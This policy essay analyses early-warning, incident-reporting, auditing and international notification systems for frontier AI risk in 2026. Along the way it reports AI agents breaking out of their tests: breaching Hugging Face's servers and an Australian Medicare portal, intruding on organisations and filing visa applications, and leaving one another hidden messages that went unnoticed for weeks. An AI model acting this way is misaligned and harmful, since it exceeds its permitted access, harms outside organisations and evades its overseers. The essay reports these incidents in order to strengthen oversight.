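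On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would last longer if safety had not improved enough by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He still rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, although Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

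The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which could put off fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it as progress speeds up. These figures come from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. They also leave out the delay's main purpose. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the delay freed staff to work on safety and helped the company fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

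Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a risk to its business. Amodei later presented the delay as a safety measure, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The earlier disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, since false statements to investors can be illegal. But Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume, and publishing the conditions for restarting would make the delay much more credible.

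### A race between two laboratories

Critics also ask whom these warnings benefit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his own company was ahead of its rivals. A leading company would make the same request whether it was sincerely worried or wanted to keep its lead, so its rivals can't tell its motive from the request alone.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem mathematically. It assumes two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

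The first result is a *hysteresis trap*, named after the physical effect in which a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory fears losing its position, so it sets its threshold for action too high, and the laboratories fail to act together even on compelling warnings. The cost-loss rule can illustrate why, using figures that are not from the paper. Suppose each of two laboratories faces a 10% chance of a $200 million loss, or $20 million on average. If both pause, each pays $5 million. If only one pauses, it also loses a lead worth $35 million, which brings its cost to $40 million and raises its threshold from 2.5% to 20%. At a 10% risk, neither will pause alone, even though both would be better off if they paused together.

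Secrecy can make this worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose rivals see their progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the further ahead a firm can get before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down.

A public accident may not be enough to end the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a limited disaster changes little unless it also changes what companies stand to gain or lose, for example through new liability rules. The disaster can even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. Both companies paused some work after the summer's break-ins, which would be unexpected in a pure race, but the pauses were short and both released new flagship models in November.

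The second result of the two-laboratory model is that a rival will discount everything a laboratory shares if it suspects the laboratory of sharing only its most alarming evidence, since that selection makes the danger look worse. Suppose the rival starts with a 2% estimate of the danger, and a test always detects a real danger but also gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the laboratory ran one test and it was positive, the rival should raise its estimate to about 29%. But if the laboratory ran 20 such tests and would have shown only the worst result, the chance of at least one false alarm when there is no danger was 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the rival should raise its estimate only to about 3%.

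This suspicion can also hurt a sincere laboratory. If it ran only one test but the rival thinks there is an even chance that it picked the worst of 20, the rival's estimate will be about 6%. The evidence is just as good as before, but it persuades the rival far less because the rival can't see how the laboratory chose it.

The paper concludes that a laboratory's warning is most credible when its rival can almost verify it. A laboratory could make its warnings easier to verify by telling rivals in advance which tests it will run, then sharing all the results. Rivals could also rely on a third party trusted by both sides. METR already has evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to confirm to one company that the other's warning was typical of its evidence, without revealing how either company's models work. The companies would first have to change METR's contracts to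 allow this. They should do so before either has a warning to share, while neither knows which of them will need to be believed.

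## What governments can set up

A laboratory that wants others to believe its warning can also take it to a government. Unlike rivals and outside evaluators, governments can, for example, make every company report on the same terms or alert another country. They have four main options: a central warning office, an expert panel with a formal right to raise the alarm, compulsory incident reports, and a direct channel to other governments.

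### A central warning office

Clarke and Eddy's National Warning Office would belong to the Executive Office of the President, the staff who work directly for the US president. It would bring agencies together but not regulate anyone, so its influence would depend on the president's attention. It need not be expensive, since a staff of twenty at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year.

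The United States ran something similar inside its intelligence services for decades. In the mid-1970s a Strategic Warning Staff replaced the National Indications Center, where Grabo had worked. The CIA's *Quo Vadis the Strategic Warning Staff* (1981) describes the staff as a team from several agencies, based in the Pentagon with a chair from the CIA. By the end of the 1970s the country also had a national intelligence officer for warning, who advised the director of central intelligence.

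In 1992 the director, Robert Gates, overhauled this system after a critical review, the DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992). He wanted to avoid large numbers of false alarms, but also to stop anyone from simply brushing a warning aside. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning* (1992), a memo to the heads of the agencies, sets out a procedure:

1. The warning officer sends a report straight to the agency heads, if possible within an hour or two of finishing it.
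2. Each agency replies in writing, by a deadline that the warning officer sets.
3. Another official reports what information the agencies are collecting on the subject.
4. The warning officer summarises the replies for the director, who decides whether to send the warning to policymakers and whether to order a full study.
5. If the director does either, the agencies collect more on the subject.

Compulsory written replies are the part most worth copying, because they prevent an agency from blocking a warning by not answering it. The weak point is that the director alone decided whether policymakers saw the report. Gates also declined to give the warning officer a higher rank, and he limited official warnings to events no more than six months away.

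*(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) argues that agencies can use fixed time frames like this one to claim interesting work or avoid inconvenient tasks. A danger nine months away was outside Gates's limit, though some later writers would call it a textbook case for strategic warning. AI makes any fixed period harder to defend, since one danger may develop over a weekend and another over several model generations.

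James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, abolished the warning officer's post in 2011. That February he told Congress that his office would shrink after ten years of generous funding and that he was cutting functions the law did not require, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*. The warning post rested on directors' orders rather than on law, so it was easy to cut. *Change and Continuity* recounts that Clapper was also appointing a manager for every region and subject, each responsible for all the intelligence work on it. Many in the profession also believed that every analyst is a warning analyst, which makes a separate warning officer look redundant. How much each reason contributed is a matter of inference.

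Relying on every analyst to give warnings has two flaws. An analyst who has argued for a year that an attack is unlikely would have to contradict their own judgement to warn of one. Also, no manager is responsible for a danger that fits no region or subject. Clarke and Eddy designed their office for such dangers.

Their choice of the White House is less convincing. Clarke himself writes in The Pennsylvania Gazette that the White House put a gag order on the climate scientist James Hansen after he testified to Congress in 1988. White House offices also don't always last. In 2018 the National Security Council dissolved its directorate for pandemics, less than two years before Covid-19 appeared. Congress later required a pandemic office by law, but by the summer of 2025 it had almost no staff.

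Garber raises a different objection, that agencies such as NASA and the Centers for Disease Control already employ experts on the dangers in Clarke and Eddy's book, and that these experts lack resources. For AI, the same $6 million might do more good if it paid for extra staff at a body that tests models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But testers also need someone who will listen to their warnings. A central office seems worth having if it stays small, leaves the testing to others, and has a legal right to a written reply.

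### A panel that can raise the alarm

The European Union has given outside scientists at least part of that right. Article 68 of its AI Act creates a panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The European Commission selects them for their technical knowledge. Under rules from March 2025, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel costs little compared with a regulator, because its members keep their other jobs.

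Article 90 lets the panel send a *qualified alert* to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk" at European level. It can also send one if it thinks a model has become capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons for it. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is appropriate because an alert only starts an inquiry.

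The Commission doesn't have to start one, however. After an alert, it informs a board of national representatives and can then choose whether to use its powers, which go well beyond those a warning office would have. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or hire experts to test it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026.

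Outsiders may never hear of an alert, because Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish it. This makes it hard to judge the panel by its hit rate or its false-alarm ratio, or even to find out whether it has issued any alerts. Gates's procedure could help. If the Commission had to answer each alert in writing within a few weeks, and publish both the alert and its answer once it was safe, there would at least be a record if it ignored the panel.

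The panel's main weakness is that its members work outside the companies and have to persuade the Commission to request any developer's documents they want. The panel is therefore better suited to dangers that develop slowly and show up in published tests, such as several companies' models gaining the same worrying ability within a few months. The panel could do more if the AI Office regularly shared what it learned from incident reports and whistleblowers.

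### Compulsory incident reports

Incident reports give governments information that only the company has. California and the EU already require developers of the most capable models to file them, and New York will from January 1, 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
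| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **What counts** | Injury or death from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Similar to California's | Death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or basic rights |
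| **Models used only inside the company** | Covered | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | The AI Act's fines |

How these laws define a reportable incident matters more than the deadlines they set. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code collections, Constantin reports. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near the $1 billion that California counts as catastrophic. The breach would therefore have been reportable in California only under the clause on deception, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law was not yet in force. In Europe, Constantin writes, the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. OpenAI had not released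 it, and the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market.

Rules on early warning would work better if they required companies to report when a barrier fails, instead of waiting until someone is injured. For instance, a company would report any case in which an agent leaves its test environment or enters somebody else's system without permission. Companies would file many more reports, mostly about near misses.

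California's law requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries are useful background, but the whole series of signals before the Hugging Face breach spanned less than three months.

The public can't see the incident reports companies have filed so far because California exempts them from its public-records law. The state's first annual summary, which won't name companies, is due from January 2027. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents, which suggests how much might be missing elsewhere.

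### Why the clock matters

Several incidents in 2026 came to light months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June 18 | August | September 10, when OpenAI told the Australian government |
| An incident in a Google test | May | Not public | September, when Google confirmed it |
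| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | After it searched old transcripts in July | July 30 |
| Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete US visa applications during tests | May to August | Not public | In the news by mid-October |

The visa figures come from MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

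An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or check whether anyone altered its records. Australia's government went 84 days without knowing about one. Other developers also miss a warning when a break-in goes unreported. Google's test took place about two months before the Hugging Face breach. If Google's staff understood at the time what had happened, a prompt report could have given OpenAI a reason to examine its own tests.

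A legal deadline would have removed at most part of the Australian delay, because the clock normally starts when the company learns of an incident, and at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI did. If OpenAI found out on August 1, a 72-hour rule would have required it to report by August 4, still 47 days after the agents got in. If it found out on August 31, its ten-day wait would have met California's 15-day limit.

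Anthropic's break-ins are a stronger example of this. The company published them soon after finding them, but it had looked only because of OpenAI's trouble. A reporting deadline alone may even discourage companies from looking, since a company that never searches its transcripts never has anything to report. Laws should therefore also require regular searches, perhaps weekly for tests in which agents have tools and could reach the internet.

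Short deadlines are practical if the first report can be rough. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, before anyone can explain it. Similarly, under the EU code, a developer follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An AI developer could phone the victim and the government within 24 hours to tell them what it has seen so far. The call to the victim needs its own rule, because SB 53 requires a report to the state but not to the organisation that the agents broke into.

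The American penalties look too small to change much. A company that expects bad publicity to delay a $20 million launch has little to fear from a $1 million fine, especially if there is a good chance nobody will find out.

### Channels between states

AI incidents can also cross borders, as the Medicare case did. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. Such a channel gives neither side power over the other and needs little more than duty officers, translators and a secure line.

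Its most valuable use may be to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity grid, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for an attack by the US government. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first who had broken into its systems. A message admitting that the agents had come from a test, with technical details that Chinese officials could check, might prevent retaliation.

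Older channels have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders used it in several later crises. But in April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents later that year.

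China has sometimes not answered calls from the United States. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel is least reliable before officials have decided what to say, when the other side most needs to hear from them.

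A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the radar crews never received the notice. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

The two governments could reduce these risks by exchanging test messages every day and agreeing in advance on a few events that always require a call. These events should include AI agents entering the other country's infrastructure and the theft of a dangerous model. Officials would then not have to decide during a crisis whether calling would look weak. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel is useless for an incident that a company takes 84 days to report.

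### The Super Intelligence Force

In the US, the new Super Intelligence Force could connect some of these parts. Trump created it in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates its 120-day term from that meeting, so it should end in mid-February 2027.

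The Force set up three committees at the meeting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael of the Defense Department leads the one on reporting and response. His job includes designing ways for laboratories to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The other two committees deal with critical infrastructure and with law enforcement. The Force also commissioned a study of AI risks, and a working group will oversee the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September.

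Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. Stan notes, however, that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter does propose examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report breaches. Clayton has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider such a duty. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate the department's AI cases and be its main contact with Clayton's group (The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

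These were mostly preparations. By December the Force had leaders, committees and a deadline, but the legal duty to report was still a proposal. Michael's committee will have to define its terms carefully. Users of popular chatbots constantly attempt *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a duty to report every one would make the few that matter hard to find.

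The Force has the closeness to the president that Clarke and Eddy saw as an advantage, but also the drawback that it may not last. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress has not authorised it, and a body without that authorisation can disappear as easily as the warning officer's post did in 2011.

### Duplication, politics and defensive reports

A developer could soon have to describe one incident to California, New York, the EU and Washington, in four formats and by four deadlines. Critics of warning systems often complain of this duplication, and they are right about the forms. Governments could agree on a single first report, and SB 53 already lets California accept a federal standard in place of its own if it is at least as strict. Having two agencies assess the same report separately is still worth an extra day of an analyst's time, because one may catch what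 the other dismissed.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. Officials can bury a warning that embarrasses the president or a favoured company, or exaggerate one that suits them. Warning officers have their own reasons to exaggerate. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." An officer who expects that answer will be tempted to make the next warning sound more certain than it is.

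The Force is exposed to such pressure because its findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI. A similar conflict arose over nuclear power because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress split the agency in two in 1974.

American law also has a useful model for getting a warning past an official who might suppress it. An inspector general who finds a particularly serious problem reports it to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The agency head can add comments but can't stop the report. An AI warning office could have the same right to get its reports to Congress, and its head could serve a fixed term. The office should also state its warnings as probabilities and keep a record of how they turned out, so that both parties can see whether it exaggerates.

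The objection about self-protection is that lawyers will write the reports. They may call an escape "unexpected network activity", or send so many trivial reports that nobody can accuse the company of hiding anything. American banks and other financial firms must report suspicious transactions and can face heavy fines if they don't. In 2023 they filed about 4.6 million reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, law enforcement had followed up only about 4% of the reports that banks filed. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the institute lobbies for banks and wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, the volume suggests that many firms file mainly to protect themselves.

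Governments can make evasion harder with an incident form that requires specific facts instead of a narrative: when the activity began, when somebody first saw it, what the agent reached, what stopped it, and where the company has stored the raw logs. A government analyst should then be able to phone the engineer who saw the event, as NASA's analysts do with pilots.

How the government uses a report matters as much as the form. The Force's reporting committee belongs to the same body as its law enforcement committee. Andrew Ferguson leads the law enforcement committee and also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. A company would therefore have to admit incidents to people who might then sue it. American aviation solved this problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA and waiving some penalties. An AI law could do the same for companies that report on time,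 except in cases of recklessness or concealment. It should keep full penalties for any incident that a company knew about and left out of its reports. Those penalties will deter companies only if somebody compares the reports with the company's own logs, and compulsory audits would be a natural way to do this.

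## Checking that the system works and keeping it alive

A company that has gone five years without a disaster may have an excellent warning system or a useless one. Suppose a useless system leaves a 10% chance of disaster each year and a good one cuts that to 2%. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 59% with the useless system (0.9⁵) and 90% with the good one (0.98⁵). After five such years, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 60% confident that the system is good.

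Everyday work provides better evidence, because staff send in reports whether or not a disaster follows. For each report, a company can measure the time from observation to report, from report to verification, and from verification to decision. A long delay before reporting suggests that people hesitate to speak up. Slow verification suggests that the cadre has too few staff, and slow decisions suggest that managers are putting off unwelcome choices. The slowest cases matter at least as much as the median, because even one very late warning can leave a serious danger unaddressed.

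Two other figures show whether people take reports seriously. The first is the share of reporters who get an answer, which should be close to 100%. An automatic receipt doesn't count, because it doesn't tell the reporter what anyone checked. The second is the share of overruled warnings for which a manager wrote down a reason. This should be 100%, and an assessor should read the reasons as well as count them. It is also a bad sign if managers never overrule anything, since the cadre may be passing on only the warnings it expects them to accept.

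### The 7-1-7 target

Public health officials already time their work this way. In 2021 Thomas Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed the *7-1-7 target*. Under it, a country should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete its early response within seven days after that. The response covers seven actions, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and telling the public about the risk. The World Health Organization included the target in its programme of work published in 2025.

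Older assessments mostly scored what a country had, such as laboratories and plans. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, argue that Covid-19 showed the limits of such scores, because they don't measure how a system performs in a real emergency. They applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, applied it to 1,435 events in Thailand.

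| | Five countries, 2018 to 2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected within 7 days** | 54% | 85% |
| **Notified within 1 day** | 71% | 73% |
| **Responded within 7 days** | 49% | 83% |
| **Met all three targets** | 27% | 50% |

Ranking the countries on these figures would be unfair because officials in the five countries picked serious events, while Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria. About two-thirds of Thailand's events were single cases. Thailand's 50% also covers only the 827 events with complete dates. If none of the other 608 met all three targets, the true share would be 29%.

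Thailand did fairly well on each step but met all three targets only half the time, which is about what one would expect if the steps failed independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52). The median can also hide long delays. In the five countries, the median time to detection was six days, but the slowest detection took 157.

The timings are most useful when they lead someone to ask why a step was slow. In one Thai camp, reviewers found that aid workers had used the wrong channels to contact local health staff, which delayed detection of a diarrhoea outbreak. The authorities then introduced new rules for sharing data.

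A strict deadline can make people act faster once they have recognised a danger, but it can't help them recognise it. Thai law requires people to report the most dangerous diseases, such as Ebola, within three hours. In the group that includes these diseases, about nine in ten events reached the authorities within a day, and nearly all got a full response on time. But staff detected only about seven in ten within a week.

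An AI developer needs much shorter limits. For urgent dangers, it could aim for a day, an hour and a day:

| Step | When the clock starts | Limit | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | The first trace appears in the logs | 1 day | A person or a monitor flags it |
| **Notify** | Someone or something flags it | 1 hour | The person on call for the cadre knows about it |
| **Respond** | The cadre knows | 1 day | Staff have preserved the data, tested the claim, decided whether to pause, searched other tests for the same behaviour and told any outsiders affected |

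The first clock has to start when a warning sign is logged, even if nobody reads the log at the time. Otherwise the figures will leave out what may be the longest delay. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages for about two weeks before a team noticed. In its September incident, OpenAI reports that 18 minutes passed between unauthorised internet access and human review, which would have been well within the first two limits.

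A fast system can still make bad decisions, so a company also needs to record how often its judgements are right. Measurements of speed would not have shown anything wrong with OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its evaluation continue.

### A scorecard for one quarter

Suppose staff at a developer send the cadre 120 reports in a quarter. The cadre escalates 36 of them to managers, and 9 of those turn out to be real. It closes the other 84, but 3 of those are also real.

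| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| **Closed** | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| **Total** | 12 | 108 | 120 |

The hit rate is 75%, because the cadre escalated 9 of the 12 real dangers. The false-alarm ratio is also 75%, because 27 of the 36 escalated reports turned out not to be real dangers. The two figures match by coincidence.

The cadre is clearly doing better than chance, although a manager who gets about two false alarms a week may think it is guessing. A cadre that picked 36 reports at random would catch only three or four of the 12 real dangers on average, and would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching nine or more. It is harder to tell how much better than chance the cadre is, because with only 12 real dangers, the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 47% to 91%. A drop to 60% in the next quarter would therefore be weak evidence that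 anything had changed.

In practice, the company would know about the 9 and the 27 but probably not the 3. Once the cadre closes a report, people usually stop investigating it, and the people best placed to find a mistake are the ones who made it. If a real danger never leads to harm, or leads to harm that nobody connects with the report, the report looks the same as one about something harmless.

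This creates pressure to escalate fewer reports, because managers can see every false alarm and hardly any of the misses. Suppose the cadre responds to complaints by escalating only 12 reports in the next quarter, of which 6 are real. The false-alarm ratio falls from 75% to 50%, which looks like an improvement. But if there were again 12 real dangers, the hit rate has also fallen to 50%.

To estimate how many real dangers the cadre missed, someone outside it can fully retest a random sample of closed reports. If they retest 28 of the 84 and find one real danger, the best estimate is that the cadre missed three. But one quarter's sample is not enough. If the 84 reports included three real dangers, there would be a 29% chance that the sample contained none of them, and the company might think it had missed nothing. If the cadre misses three every quarter, the chance that four quarterly samples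 all contain none is less than 1%.

The scorecard still leaves out dangers that nobody reported. Planted test cases can give a rough idea of how many of those there are.

### What outside auditors can find

A company may count doubtful cases in its own favour, which is one reason to let outsiders check the figures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. These auditors would examine the whole company, including its safety culture, because an audit of one model that seems safe can miss a greater danger elsewhere in the company. Culture changes slowly, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests assessing it in depth once or twice a year. Serious incidents and new releases would prompt extra reviews, and software would monitor whatever changes from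 day to day.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, at a cost of roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and mostly rely on what the company tells them about how it works. They can't detect a gap between the company's documents and its practice. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors read escalation logs and decision records and interview staff about how the company really makes decisions. A warning system that exists only on paper could pass a first-level audit, so anyone checking one needs at least the second level.

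Even then, auditors could miss deliberate concealment. The two higher levels aim to detect it, but Brundage and colleagues don't think they are feasible yet. They also worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, and they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, though they openly acknowledge that the cheapest kind can establish little.

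Until such audits are common, outsiders have to rely mainly on what developers publish. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve safety frameworks and gave eight companies 10% or less for risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising to interview engineers about early signs of risk and to hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, xAI partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

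These scores are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies, because Stelling and colleagues graded the documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, the usual summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the August version xAI wrote only that it "may notify" them. It is best to test each promise. For example, if a company promises regular drills, an assessor can ask for the dates and results of the last two.

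The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted documents. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

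California and New York have no such requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

The company will still choose and pay its auditor. The audit also covers compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. Those rules let a developer write many of its own commitments, so a company that promises little will find it easier to comply. The audit rules don't mention culture, but they require a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. That gives an auditor good grounds to ask for escalation logs and a list of overruled warnings.

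### How warning systems decay

A system that passes an audit can still stop working a few years later without anyone closing it. In the 1990s Canada set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network to search the world's news for signs of outbreaks. In the years before Covid-19, managers moved some of its analysts to other work and required senior approval for alerts. In May 2019 the alerts stopped, although the network still had staff and a budget. On the night of December 30, analysts spotted a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and included it in their next daily summary, but the network sent no alert.

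Each of these changes looks reasonable during quiet years. Managers move people who haven't found anything lately to more urgent work, and reviewers who expect to find nothing start filling in the form without reading the transcript. The people who remember why the work mattered gradually leave. If 30% of those who handled the last serious incident leave each year, about 17% will remain after five years, or one person from a team of six.

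Regular exercises are probably the best defence, because they give staff something to find in a year without real dangers. They also give more accurate timings than real events, because the organisers know exactly when the signal appeared. A company could run one every quarter, with at least one a year at night or on a weekend, and make them harder if everyone passes every time.

Rotation helps too, but it speeds up the loss of institutional memory. With three-year terms, after three quiet years nobody in the cadre will have handled a real danger as a member. Former members can stay on as reserves and help run the exercises. Thailand has added the 7-1-7 method to its training for field epidemiologists, so that the method's use depends less on the officials who introduced it.

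Published reviews make it harder to let the work lapse, because outsiders can notice when one is missing. Thai officials review outbreak investigations after closing them, usually with the people who took part. An AI developer could do the same each quarter for one hit, one false alarm and one overruled warning, then publish a summary with the scorecard. It should publish its estimate of missed dangers next to the false-alarm ratio, because publishing the ratio alone would encourage the cadre to stay silent.

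A protected fund lets the cadre act without first asking for money. Bochner and colleagues found that 9 of the 56 reported obstacles to a fast response involved a lack of readily available resources. They also cite a study from Nigeria, where responses became faster after the country set up a revolving fund for outbreak investigations. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, so a reserve of about that size would let a cadre begin a large investigation on the day of an incident.

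Taking these measurements can create paperwork. Thai officials had to look for dates in several documents, phone local teams when dates were missing and enter some data twice. Only 60% of events had the dates needed to measure how long the response took. An AI developer can avoid most of this work by having its ticketing system record the times automatically.

### A checklist for assessors

The assessor should choose which cases to examine, because a company would probably choose its best ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason.

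| Evidence to ask for | What to check | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time records for 20 urgent reports | How long each step took, including in the slowest cases | The clock starts only when someone files a report |
| Ten closed reports, picked at random | Whether a fresh expert would also have closed them | Nobody can say what the cadre tested |
| Replies to ten reporters, and private interviews with three of them | Whether they learned what the cadre found, and would report again | Automatic receipts count as replies |
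| Every warning that managers overruled in the past year | Whether the written reason disputes a specific estimate | The reason is the launch date, or there are no overruled warnings |
| The last four scorecards | How the company estimated the dangers it missed | The company reports no misses and has never looked for any |
| Results of the last two surprise exercises | What people missed, and what changed afterwards | Everyone knew the date |
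| Action thresholds, with every past version | Who approved each change, and why | A threshold rose just before a model would have crossed it |
| A list of high-risk tests that ran without a working monitor | Whether it matches the system logs | Nobody keeps such a list |
| The cadre's budget, vacancies and working hours for three years | How much time goes on routine approvals | The budget is intact but half the posts are empty |
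| Recommendations from earlier reviews | Whether someone tested each repair | The same recommendation appears every year |
| The on-call number | Whether someone with the right to pause a test answers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Voicemail |
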